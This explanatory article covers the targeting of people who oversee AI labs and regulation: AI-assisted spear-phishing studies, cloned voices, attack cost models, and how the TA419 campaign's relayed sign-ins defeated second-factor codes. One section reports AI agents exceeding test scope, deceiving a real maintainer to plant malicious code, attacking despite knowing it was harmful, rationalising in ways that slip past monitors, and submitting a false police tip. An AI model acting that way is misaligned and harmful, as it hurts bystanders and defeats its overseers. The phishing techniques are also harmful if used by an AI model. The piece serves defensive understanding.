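# Targeted manipulation of the people who oversee AI labs and AI regulation

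## Who oversees AI development and why they are worth targeting

Targeted manipulation of AI overseers means deceiving, spying on, pressuring or stealing accounts from particular people because they help check how companies develop artificial intelligence (AI). An overseer is anyone whose job is to check, approve, restrict or advise on that development. Some overseers work inside the AI companies, or labs. Others sit on the labs' boards, test their models from outside, regulate the labs, or advise regulators. There are few overseers, and a model's release or a clause in a law can depend on a handful of them.

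Manipulating overseers overlaps with stealing technology, especially model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Someone who breaks into an evaluator's account may want trade secrets, but may just as well want to learn what the evaluator is about to publish, or to change it.

Social engineering is getting access or information by deceiving a person instead of breaking a machine, as when a caller pretends to be from the bank and asks for a card number. Spear phishing does this through written messages aimed at one person or a few. For example, a school treasurer might get an email that appears to be from the head teacher, mentions last week's trip and asks for payment of an invoice. Such messages often aim to steal credentials, which prove a person's identity to a computer system, such as the password and code for an online bank account. Insider risk is the risk that someone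 with authorised access causes harm, whether intentionally, under pressure or because they were deceived. A pharmacy assistant might be deceived into reading out a patient's record to a caller posing as a doctor. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to change opinions or decisions while hiding who is behind it. A small example is a builder paying for fifty letters from "local residents" before a planning vote.

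### Five groups of overseers

The overseers closest to a model are the safety researchers its developer employs. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The group's role is set out in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, pointed out that a second, narrower rulebook from May 2026 omits this role. Staff on duty make smaller decisions. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to a test of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own through software) and advised that there was no need to stop it. The next month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another firm. People in these jobs see unreleased models,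 their test results, and the weaknesses in their safeguards.

Directors and trustees sit above the staff. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, can require changes to a model or halt its release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models too, and that nobody had pushed back. In November 2025, Kolter would not tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Even a delay was therefore secret, and a rival planning a launch would have wanted to know about it.

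Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as having five members with no financial stake in the company, who choose and remove part of its board. By October 2026 they controlled four of the seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Trustees also advise the leadership on major decisions (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), so they presumably learn of the company's plans early. However, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to the interpretation of Anthropic's stock-market filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

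Outside evaluators have gained a good deal of access to AI labs in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests what the most advanced models can do, used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In October Anthropic began giving a METR team roughly the access of an employee, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reported that the team has six researchers, with company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed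 the agreements but found that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

METR's influence comes from what it publishes, but its staff also know much that is never published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Evaluators also learn where a lab's defences are weak. METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises in which its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities both times.

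Regulators and legislators can impose legal obligations on AI companies. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to become a public benefit corporation, including that directors consider only the company's mission in decisions on safety and security. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, their reviews lasted a year. The reviews probably left both offices with company documents that few outsiders have seen. California's legislature also passed SB 53, under which OpenAI risks penalties if it fails to follow its governance framework. At the federal level, staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, evaluate advanced models, including for capabilities that matter to national security. Foreign governments would be at least as interested in the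 results as companies would.

Policy advisers at think tanks and universities can speed up or slow down a proposal by backing or criticising it, though they don't make the decision themselves and their influence depends on who listens to them. Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is also one of Anthropic's trustees. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist and a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, has also been a trustee since October 2026. The confidential material in an adviser's mailbox is likely to be more discussion than data, including draft recommendations, early word of what officials are considering, and the addresses of people who will open a message from that adviser.

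### What an attacker may want

An attacker may only want information, such as what a test found, whether a committee is about to ask for a delay, or what an export rule will contain. Jones (2026), in *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns*, wrote that the purpose of that year's phishing was to gain insight into American strategy and regulation. This kind of spying does not interfere with the overseer's decision, and the overseer may never notice it. It is also the form of targeting that is hardest to distinguish from technology theft. For example, the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment could help a competitor build better models, and it would also show how METR had reached its view of Anthropic's risks.

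Steering is more ambitious. The overseer stays in place and still makes the decision, but on false information or under hidden pressure. For example, OpenAI's committee delays a model by making a formal request or just asking for more data, so someone who wanted the model out sooner would have to convince the members that the data were complete. Someone who wanted it held back could supply a false alarm. Plenty of lawful influence resembles steering but involves no concealment or threat. Not For Private Gain, for instance, objects that two new directors on both of OpenAI's boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. That may be a conflict of interest, but it is public and anyone can dispute it.

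An attacker can also disable overseers by discrediting them, frightening them or getting them removed. Anthropic's board shows how much one person can matter. In early October 2026, one of the Trust's four seats on the board was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, so the Trust had lost its majority. One of the others is the chief executive, who breaks ties, according to loops. Ordinary turnover often creates such gaps. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026 and stepped down that summer to join Anthropic as an executive, which left a vacancy among the trustees themselves. A smear campaign or a threat against a family could also create a vacancy, at a time the attacker chooses.

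### Who might try

States have the clearest record of targeting policy experts. Hipolito (2025), in *Chinese cyber group targets US policy bodies during trade talks*, reports that in 2025 a group aligned with the Chinese state posed as the US-China Business Council and as a senior figure in Congress to reach people in government, universities and think tanks during trade talks. Cybersecurity Help's *Iran-linked UNK_SmudgedSerpent hackers target academics and policy experts amid regional tensions* reports that an Iran-linked group impersonated well-known think-tank figures and targeted more than 20 American specialists on Iran. Neither campaign was about AI, but they suggest that governments consider advisers worth targeting, and AI now ranks with trade and Iran as a subject of state interest. Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, reports that in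 2026 a different China-aligned group sent phishing messages to AI policy experts, though the investigators did not link that activity directly to the Chinese government.

Anthropic's redactions show that competitors have a motive to target METR, since the company judged that the evidence METR holds could speed up other developers. The redactions do not show that any competitor has tried.

People inside the overseen company have the most immediate stake in an oversight decision. Delaying a model delays revenue, and Kahn expects Anthropic's planned share sale, which could value the company at more than $2 trillion, to put its governance under growing pressure. Insiders already control much of what a director or evaluator sees, so they don't need to break into anything. However, Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee met no resistance when it asked for delays, though its members could report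 only the resistance they noticed.

Criminals mostly want something they can use or sell. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes one of the two security incidents that METR disclosed in August 2026. Thieves took a key to a developer's publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks. The developer had given METR the credits for free, and METR found no evidence that the thieves had reached sensitive information. Such thieves don't need to care about AI policy, but one who found confidential test results could sell them to someone who does.

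The last possible attacker is the AI system being overseen. According to Not For Private Gain, around 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during the July 2026 incident and stole internal credentials there. Agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. METR had already concluded in its Frontier Risk Report that agents in use inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda drawn from interviews and a workshop with security experts, includes attacks by AI systems on their own host infrastructure among the threats that need study. The July agents went after computers and credentials. Deceiving a particular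 evaluator or director would be a further step, though human attackers often start with stolen credentials when they attempt it.

### Why some overseers are easier to reach than engineers

Large labs have security departments that protect their engineers. Overseers look like easier targets because they are few, well known, in contact with many outsiders and short of money for security. The evidence for these four claims is uneven.

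Few people hold these oversight roles. OpenAI's committee had four members in late 2025 and has since added Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Anthropic's Trust had four trustees and one vacant seat in October 2026. Some of these people also hold several posts. Christiano is a senior technical adviser at CAISI, where he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal addresses the conflict of interest but does less for security, because an intruder who got into the accounts of someone with posts at two institutions might find contacts from both.

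The public record also links named people to decisions. Kolter and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, are the only two people named in OpenAI's long agreement with the state. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study, credits eleven contributors and links to a personal page for each. Engineers have public profiles too, but with overseers an outsider can often work out who has a say in which decision, and oversight could hardly be accountable if that were secret.

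METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is partnering with the AI Security Institute, a British government body, gives technical help to the European AI Office, and belongs to a US government consortium and a California cybersecurity task force. An unexpected message from any of these organizations would look normal to METR's staff. Policy advisers also have to respond to strangers to do their job well, unlike engineers who build training software, who can ignore them with little harm to their work.

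The claim about small security budgets is the weakest. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its filing, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, about 1,800 times as much. But neither figure is a security budget, and METR takes precautions. It restricts access to most of its services to approved devices and lets researchers see test transcripts only from models they have permission to use (METR, 2026). After someone stole its key to a developer's models, METR had a security consultant check its own findings and tightened its rules on where staff may keep credentials (METR, 2026).

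Part-time overseers may be worse off. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's committee has its own staff to support its oversight. A trustee who teaches at Harvard or runs a think tank probably handles some correspondence on systems that the AI company neither owns nor monitors. This is an inference from their jobs, because the published accounts of these bodies don't describe how members protect their mail. Gekker and colleagues judge that no single company can handle state attackers alone, and a nonprofit or a lone professor has far less money than the labs.

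## How AI makes personal deception cheaper and more convincing

Deceiving a particular person used to take hours of skilled work: reading about the target, inventing a believable reason to write, keeping up a correspondence and picking the right moment to ask for something. Language models can now do most of this for a few cents per target. How much this change endangers overseers depends on how effective the deceptions are and on which overseers were previously too much trouble to target.

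### The stages of a targeted deception

An attacker usually starts by finding out where the target works, what they are working on and whom they know. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool in which a language model searched the web for a person, typically read two to five sources, and wrote a profile. The profile was accurate and useful for 88% of the people in the experiment, and described somebody else for 4%. Collecting the same information by hand took the researchers more than 23 minutes per person. Their tool started with each person's university and field, while *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) needed only an email address. Most overseers have enough of a public record to be profiled in this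 way.

The attacker next needs a pretext, a false reason for getting in touch. Most people have learned to ignore generic pretexts, such as a warning that their mailbox is full. A message that mentions the target's current project or a colleague is harder to dismiss. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) evaluates personalised pretexts in AI-written messages. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that readers found AI-written messages realistic when the messages drew on public social media posts. It measured opinions, not behaviour, so its ratings can't be used to estimate how many people would fall for such a message at work.

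AI helps a great deal with the language of a first approach. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes a small network of ChatGPT accounts whose operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and mostly worked during business hours in mainland China. They posed as staff of three organisations with an interest in geopolitics, including a news outlet and a consultancy called Visionary Advisory Group. In private, they described these organisations as fronts for collecting intelligence. They used ChatGPT to translate their approaches into English, some of which were public replies to journalists and researchers, while others looked like private messages. According to one translated text, the consultancy wanted information about American economic and financial policy and would pay $2,000 an hour for an interview. The operators also used ChatGPT to translate offers to buy classified documents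 and to polish a letter to a US senator about an official's nomination.

VAGue Focus combined spying with attempted influence, and it targeted the kind of people who advise governments. Paid interviews are common in policy work, so an adviser who accepted one might never have realised who was asking. But OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent the letter to the senator, and had too little evidence to judge whether the private approaches worked. The public posts attracted few real readers. The operators were also careless with work they had not given to ChatGPT, and left Chinese characters in the menu of the English version of the consultancy's website.

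AI may help an attacker most with building trust, the part of deception that takes the most patience. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an experiment on romance scams, participants chatted for seven days with a human partner and with an AI partner working from the same instructions. At the end, 46% complied with the AI partner's request and 18% with the human's. Participants also reported trusting the AI partner more. Romantic chat differs greatly from professional correspondence, and nobody has shown that an evaluator would warm to an AI posing as a co-author. Still, software can keep up hundreds of friendships at once, more than a human deceiver could, and answer each person within seconds.

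AI probably changes the last stage, the request, the least. The attacker still has to ask for something the target can give and might agree to, such as a login, a file or an opinion about a draft rule.

### What the phishing experiments measured

The usual baseline is the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues. They recruited 101 volunteers through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offered each a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25 and recorded how many clicked the link in the email.

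| Who wrote the email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Generic scam email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

In groups of this size, one person changes the rate by four percentage points, so the last three rates are practically the same. Human help mostly meant changing a word or two. The people checking the AI's work corrected its research in 8% of cases and its text in 48%.

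A year earlier, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested 112 people and recorded click rates of 19–28% for generic emails, 30–44% for GPT-4 emails, 69–79% for an expert method, and 43–81% for the two combined. Part of AI's apparent gain on human experts between the two experiments may have nothing to do with AI, because the experts' own rate was much lower in 2024 and the pretexts were different. The experts in 2024 also wrote one email for their whole group, offering a place in a research project open to all disciplines, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. An expert who spent half an hour on every target might have done better than 54%. The 2024 experiment does show that AI can match that kind of expert group email without the labour. Researching and writing one email took the researchers about 34 minutes by hand, and cost about four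 cents with AI.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same four click rates. It is the journal version of the 2024 experiment and adds no evidence about newer models.

The experiment by Czybik and colleagues adds to the evidence mainly because of its size and its participants. According to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026), they sent emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, who had not signed up for a study. The security vendor Phishing Tackle reported that personalised messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost roughly three US cents each. The advantage was smaller than in 2024, when it was more than fourfold. Employees may be warier than student volunteers, or an email address may have given the software less information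 to use.

After clicking a phishing link, the victim usually still has to type in a password, approve a sign-in or open a file before the attacker gains anything. Security software may intervene at each step, although a fake page that copies a login session can get past some of these barriers. Heiding and colleagues did not test what happens after the click. For their cost estimates, they used a figure from online marketing, where a median of 2.35% of clicks lead to a sale. If phishing were similar, a 54% click rate would mean that about 13 in every 1,000 recipients gave the attacker anything of value. The researchers acknowledge that this is a guess, but it is a more sensible measure of the threat than the click rate.

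Click rates can also understate the danger. Only 60 of the 101 volunteers clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so some of the others may never have seen the email. And a spy who wants to know what a regulator is thinking can learn it from a frank reply, without any click.

Neither click experiment tested overseers, whose true click rate could be well below 54% or, with a good enough pretext, close to it. The volunteers had agreed to receive emails and had told the researchers their field, and many were presumably glad to hear about research posts. An evaluator or a regulator has more reason to be suspicious and has often had security training, but can't ignore every stranger.

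The same models can help defenders. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, rate 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It flagged 97% of the phishing emails, including every one the human experts wrote, and none of the legitimate ones. But 18 legitimate emails are too few to tell how often such a filter would block an overseer's real mail. A good imitation of a workshop invitation may contain the same words as a real one and differ only in who sent it.

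### Cloned voices and video

Software can learn a person's voice from recordings and then read any text aloud in that voice. Directors and officials who testify, lecture or appear on podcasts produce recordings that can be used for this.

In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former senior federal and state officials, or people in contact with them. The impostors tried to build rapport with their targets and then get into their personal accounts. The FBI said that contact details from one account could help the impostors deceive other officials. In July 2025 a State Department cable warned diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing. The impostor had contacted at least five people, including three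 foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and had left voicemails for at least two of them.

Live video can also be faked. In September 2024 Senate security staff alerted lawmakers to a video call in which someone with the face and voice of Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister, had spoken to Ben Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Cardin became suspicious when the caller pressed him for opinions on politically charged questions, and he ended the call. Of these cases, this one most resembles an attack on an AI overseer, because the caller apparently wanted statements from a powerful committee chair rather than a password. A caller who asked less suspicious questions might have kept him talking longer.

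Official warnings show that people make these attempts, but contain little information about how often the attempts succeed. They also don't show that the voices were essential. Many of the messages in the FBI's warning were plain text, which an impostor could have written without AI. But voice cloning does make a familiar voice less reliable as a sign of who is calling. A board member who knows the chair mainly from calls may have had no other way to check.

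### Costs, and whom AI adds to the list

A simple formula shows which targets are worth an attacker's trouble:

profit = N(pv − c) − F

Ignoring setup costs, an attack is profitable when the value of a success is greater than the cost per target divided by the chance of success. Suppose that chance is 1%. If each attempt takes $200 of skilled labour, a success must be worth more than $20,000. If AI cuts the cost to $1, a success only has to be worth more than $100.

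| Value of a success | Profit per target at $200 | Profit per target at $1 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $9,800 | $9,999 |
| $10,000 | −$100 | $99 |
| $50 | −$199.50 | −$0.50 |

A senior overseer plausibly belongs in the top row. A rival company or foreign government might value early news of a delayed model or a new export rule at far more than $20,000, so it already had reason to pay for a hand-made attack. AI raises the attacker's profit by only 2%. AI makes the most difference in the middle row, where it turns a loss into a profit. Assistants, relatives, junior analysts and the staff of small organisations probably belong there, often because of who they know. If an assistant's account gives an attacker a 1% chance of reaching something worth $1 million, the account is worth $10,000 to them.

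There is some support for this reasoning. Phishing Tackle wrote that the cost of research was why attackers had mostly reserved targeted messages for finance directors and system administrators and sent everyone else generic ones. Heiding and colleagues found that full automation was generally the most profitable approach, but made an exception for single targets of great importance, such as John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, whose emails Russian hackers stole. An attacker can easily afford to have a person check every word sent to such a target.

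However, attackers need skilled staff as well as money. An intelligence service has only so many officers who write good English and understand AI policy, and AI relieves that shortage. AI could therefore lead to more attempts on senior overseers too. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 50 independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a target who spots one will be more careful with the next, but more attempts still raise the attacker's chance of success.

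The price per message leaves out the cost of building the tool. Heiding and colleagues estimated that theirs took 260 hours to develop, or about $16,120 in engineering time. An attacker who built one from scratch would have to use it on 81 people before it became cheaper than writing approaches by hand at $200 each. Spread over 300 targets, development adds $54 to the cost of each and raises the value at which an attack pays from $100 to about $5,500. At that threshold, many assistants would still be worth targeting, but people with little access would not. Attackers can avoid most of this expense by using an ordinary chatbot, as the VAGue Focus operators did, but they then have to do more of the work themselves.

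Ordinary criminals have little reason to single out overseers. Heiding and colleagues' model puts the average takings from a successful phish at $136. With the 2.35% conversion rate and American wages, human experts lost about $31 an hour, while the automated tool earned about $66. But even at lower Russian wages, the tool had to reach 10,213 people to recover its development cost, and there are far fewer AI overseers than that. A criminal is more likely to reach them by accident, because their names are on a list of everyone at a university.

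The formula also leaves out the losses from getting caught. People in AI oversight know one another, so a single report can warn all of them. Suppose exposure would cost a state $100,000 in lost access and wasted preparation, and each message carries a 1% risk of it. Each message then carries an expected loss of $1,000, however cheap the AI is. If about 1% of messages succeed, sending one is worthwhile only if success is worth more than about $100,000. A careful spy would therefore write to few people even if the AI were free. AI probably does add assistants, relatives and small organisations to the list of targets, but mainly for attackers who don't mind being noticed.

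### AI agents that tried to deceive people without being asked

In July 2026 AI agents tried to deceive real people although nobody had told them to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could hack into simulated networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the 122 runs agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five.

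In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used several invented identities to urge one of them to approve the code. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 still went through the same stages as a human deceiver, from research to request. It targeted a person whose approval it needed, and a safety committee or an evaluator is in the same position when a model is up for release.

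The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. But in other runs agents behaved this way even with the correct instructions. AISI could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real.

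In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined what the agent understood. They restarted Mythos 5 in a simulation from a summary of its earlier work, just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, the model usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

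Five other models from both Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did not attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it was more aware it might be under evaluation. So asking a model whether it would deceive someone is a poor way to predict whether it will. Reading its reasoning may not help much either, because Mythos 5 often justified itself with bad arguments, for example that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file meant for AI coding assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such excuses can make misbehaviour harder for monitoring systems to catch.

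Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder behaviour. Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data without the required token or payment, and got around limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company attributed most cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

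On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a web form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages, and one of those pages was about the murder. The tip claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the page gave no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. An attorney general who takes complaints about AI companies through a public form could receive invented evidence in the same way, and a complaint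 that mentioned real products and employees would be much harder to dismiss as spam.

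## How logins are stolen from AI policy experts and lab staff

The best documented attack on AI overseers is a phishing campaign against American AI policy experts in 2026. The main account is *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), published on 1 October by the email security company Proofpoint, which calls the group behind the campaign TA419. Nobody had publicly reported on the group before, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*.

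### The TA419 campaign

TA419 had been trying to steal logins since at least April 2025, well before it turned to AI. Its targets were staff of think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan. According to Otto, it also registered web addresses resembling those of real organisations, including the World Economic Forum and the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank. Proofpoint regards the group's interest in AI as an extension of its earlier interest in defence, energy and foreign policy. The group probably added AI policy experts to its existing targets.

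In February 2026 an AI policy analyst at an American think tank received an email in the name of a senior Anthropic employee, asking for feedback on the military's use of Claude. The request was plausible because the subject was highly controversial at the time and labs do consult outside experts. An AI policy analyst would probably welcome the chance to give Anthropic their views.

From 8 July the group sent emails posing as Lynne Parker, who had helped to lead the White House's science and technology policy office, and later as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist who specialises in foreign policy. Some emails invited the recipient to join a non-existent "AI Policy Advisory Committee". Others asked for help with a report on AI export controls for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose chair had taken the faked video call from "Kuleba" two years earlier. Policy experts often get genuine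 requests like these. Parker had also left government, so a private email address would not look odd, whereas people expect a serving official to use a government one.

The attackers sent a shortened link, supposedly to more information, only to people who replied to a first message. That message contained no request for a password and no link to a sign-in page. This approach takes the attackers longer, but a spam filter has little to detect in a harmless first message, and an expert who has already replied expects a follow-up. Few people ever see the link, so few can examine or report it. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, adds that some later messages carried files containing malware, while Otto and Mascellino describe only the sign-in page method.

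The hackers targeted fewer than ten people at several organisations who worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Reuters named one of them, Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy. Parker told Reuters that Engler was one of two people who received suspicious emails early on. The hackers wanted the experts' emails, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026).

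Impersonation also harms the person whose name is used. After ICIJ, a Washington-based organisation of investigative journalists, published a 2025 investigation of Beijing's tactics, someone posed as Chen, a reporter in its network. Chen complained that the impersonators were using reporters' credibility to collect intelligence. Similarly, experts who have read about TA419 may hesitate to answer a genuine invitation from Parker.

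### How a relayed sign-in gets past a code

TA419 used an adversary-in-the-middle attack, in which a fake page relays a real sign-in and copies what passes through it. A simpler fake page just stores whatever people type. The thief can try the stolen password later, but the real service will require a second proof, such as a code from the owner's phone. A relay gets past this by carrying out the real sign-in while the owner is still at the keyboard to supply that proof.

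The link led through several other sites to a page that looked like a document shared on OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. A Microsoft sign-in window seemed to open on top of it, but the window was a fake drawn inside the page, as Woollacott (2026) explained in *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*. A website cannot alter the address bar of a real browser window, whereas a drawn window can display any address. Someone who checked the address before typing a password might therefore still have been deceived.

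Behind the counterfeit window, the attacker's server passed everything back and forth between the expert and Microsoft.

| Stage | What the expert sees | What Microsoft sees | What the attacker can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the link | A shared document and a sign-in window | A request to start signing in | Nothing useful yet |
| Entering the password | The usual password box | The correct password | The password |
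| Giving the second proof | The usual request for a code | The correct code, in time | The code, which soon expires |
| Finishing | A sign-in that looks normal | A successful sign-in | The session token |

Microsoft's checks all work as intended, and they accept the sign-in because the account's owner entered the correct password and code. Mascellino notes that the sign-in also passes conditional access checks, the extra rules an organisation can set for who may log in and under what conditions.

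A code from a phone protects against a thief who has only the password. It shows that the owner is taking part in the sign-in, but not which page the owner typed it into. Codes often expire after about 30 seconds, but a phishing server can pass them to the real site immediately. Tapping "approve" on a phone doesn't help either, because the request comes from a real attempt to sign in to the account at that moment.

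The session token is more useful to the attacker than the password. Websites issue a token when someone signs in and then accept it as proof of identity, so that people don't have to enter a code every time they open a message. Microsoft issues the token to whichever computer completed the sign-in, which in this attack is the attacker's server. The attacker can then open the mailbox without the password or the phone. TA419's software also automatically chose the option to stay signed in, so that the stolen session would last longer.

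Proofpoint advised organisations to adopt passkeys, which work only on the genuine site. It also told likely targets to treat unexpected approaches about their own subject as a possible first stage of an attack, and to check them through a separate channel. For the July emails, that could have meant phoning Parker on a number the expert already had.

### The link to China and the unknown outcome

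Proofpoint linked TA419 to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets, according to Stan. Each clue is weak by itself, because hacking groups can share malware and rent servers in other countries, and many governments and companies want to know what the United States will do about chip exports. The clues are more convincing together, especially alongside more than a year of attempts on American and Japanese defence and foreign policy organisations.

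Proofpoint calls TA419 "China-aligned" and thinks its campaigns probably feed Chinese intelligence gathering on American AI policy, but it does not directly link the campaigns to the Chinese government. The headlines about "Chinese hackers" in AsiaOne and Woollacott's article are more definite. China has repeatedly denied conducting cyber espionage and accuses the United States of cyber operations against Chinese interests. These general denials offer no other explanation for the TA419 emails.

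Proofpoint did not identify any victims or say whether TA419 got into any accounts. All the attempts may have failed, but the lack of a reported break-in is only weak evidence of that. An email security company can see a suspicious message arrive more easily than it can see what happens afterwards in the recipient's Microsoft account, and a relayed sign-in looks normal to the victim.

Targeting just nine people could have been enough to steal an account. Nobody knows how often AI policy experts fall for an approach like this. If one in ten did, and each decided independently, nine attempts would have about a 61% chance of yielding at least one account. If one in a hundred did, the chance would be about 9%. Experts who know one another would probably tell each other about the attempts, which would lower both figures.

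Proofpoint may also have undercounted the targets, since it presumably finds fewer of the messages sent to personal mailboxes and to organisations that don't use its products.

### Two earlier campaigns

In May 2024, a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and emailed a small number of OpenAI employees at their corporate and personal addresses (OpenAI, *SweetSpecter*, 2024). Anyone who opened the attached file would have seen a list of what looked like ChatGPT error messages. In the background, the file would have installed malware that let the group run commands on the computer, take screenshots and copy data.

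OpenAI learned of the emails from an outside tip. It then contacted the employees who seemed to be targets and found that its existing security had kept the messages out of their corporate inboxes. It did not report what happened to the emails sent to personal accounts. A lab's filters don't cover those accounts, so the emails sent there were more likely to succeed.

Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported that month that a Chinese-speaking group had sent malware to fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organisation. Axios did not name the organisation, but these were probably the same emails, because the month matches and OpenAI credits Axios' source, Proofpoint, for its image of the message. Axios presented the campaign as an attempt to steal trade secrets. OpenAI believed it was the first time anyone had publicly identified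 an American AI company among SweetSpecter's targets. SweetSpecter was previously known for targeting political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, so it may also have had political interests in OpenAI.

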